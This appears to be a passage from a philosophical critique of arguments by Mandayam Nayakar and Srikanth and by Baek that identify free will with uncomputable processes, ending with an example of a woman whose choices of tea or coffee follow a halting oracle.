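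In *Uncomputability and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) identify free will with an uncomputable process and conclude that no AI could simulate it. They imagine an agent whose natural desires conflict with its rational understanding. A number α between 0 and 1 measures the agent's power to follow its understanding. A saint, with α = 1, always does good, while a conscientious criminal, with α = 0.5, does good half the time. They say α is in general uncomputable.

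To show that no algorithm can predict such agents, they suppose that one exists and use it to write a program that does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts for it. The contradiction is real, but the defiant agent is itself a program, so the proof shows that no program can predict all programs, not that any particular agent is uncomputable. The saint is the freest agent in their model, yet the number 1 is computable and the saint's conduct is perfectly predictable, so a computer could easily imitate the saint. They also accept that no experiment could demonstrate free will as they define it. According to their paper, MacKay denied that his own argument was connected with Gödel's theorem or uncomputability.

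Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2014), in *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will*, respond to the worry that a higher law might govern the will's departures from physical law. They propose an endless series of levels, each with a higher law that the will can also depart from, and match the levels to increasingly powerful oracles. This postpones the original difficulty without solving it, because at every level one can still ask whether the agent controls the departure, and the only answer is to move up another level.

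Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, defines a free action as the execution of an uncomputable function. A cat that sees a rat simply chases it, but a person who sees a doughnut can notice the urge to eat it and ask whether to give in. Baek compares this self-examination to a program that takes its own text as input. The comparison undermines the definition, because any function a program calculates is computable, even if the program examines its own text.

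Any finite list of choices is computable, so only a rule that covers infinitely many cases can be uncomputable. Imagine a woman whose brain contains an oracle for the halting problem. Each morning the oracle checks the next program on an endless list, and she drinks tea if the program halts and coffee if it never does. If she lived forever, no Turing machine could reproduce the whole series of her drinks. But she would have no more control over them than if she followed the digits of π. A libertarian about free will should not call her free either, since the list and the oracle's answers determine every drink in advance. Her neighbour, who drinks tea because he likes it, surely has a better claim to be choosing freely, even though everyone who knows him can predict what he will drink.
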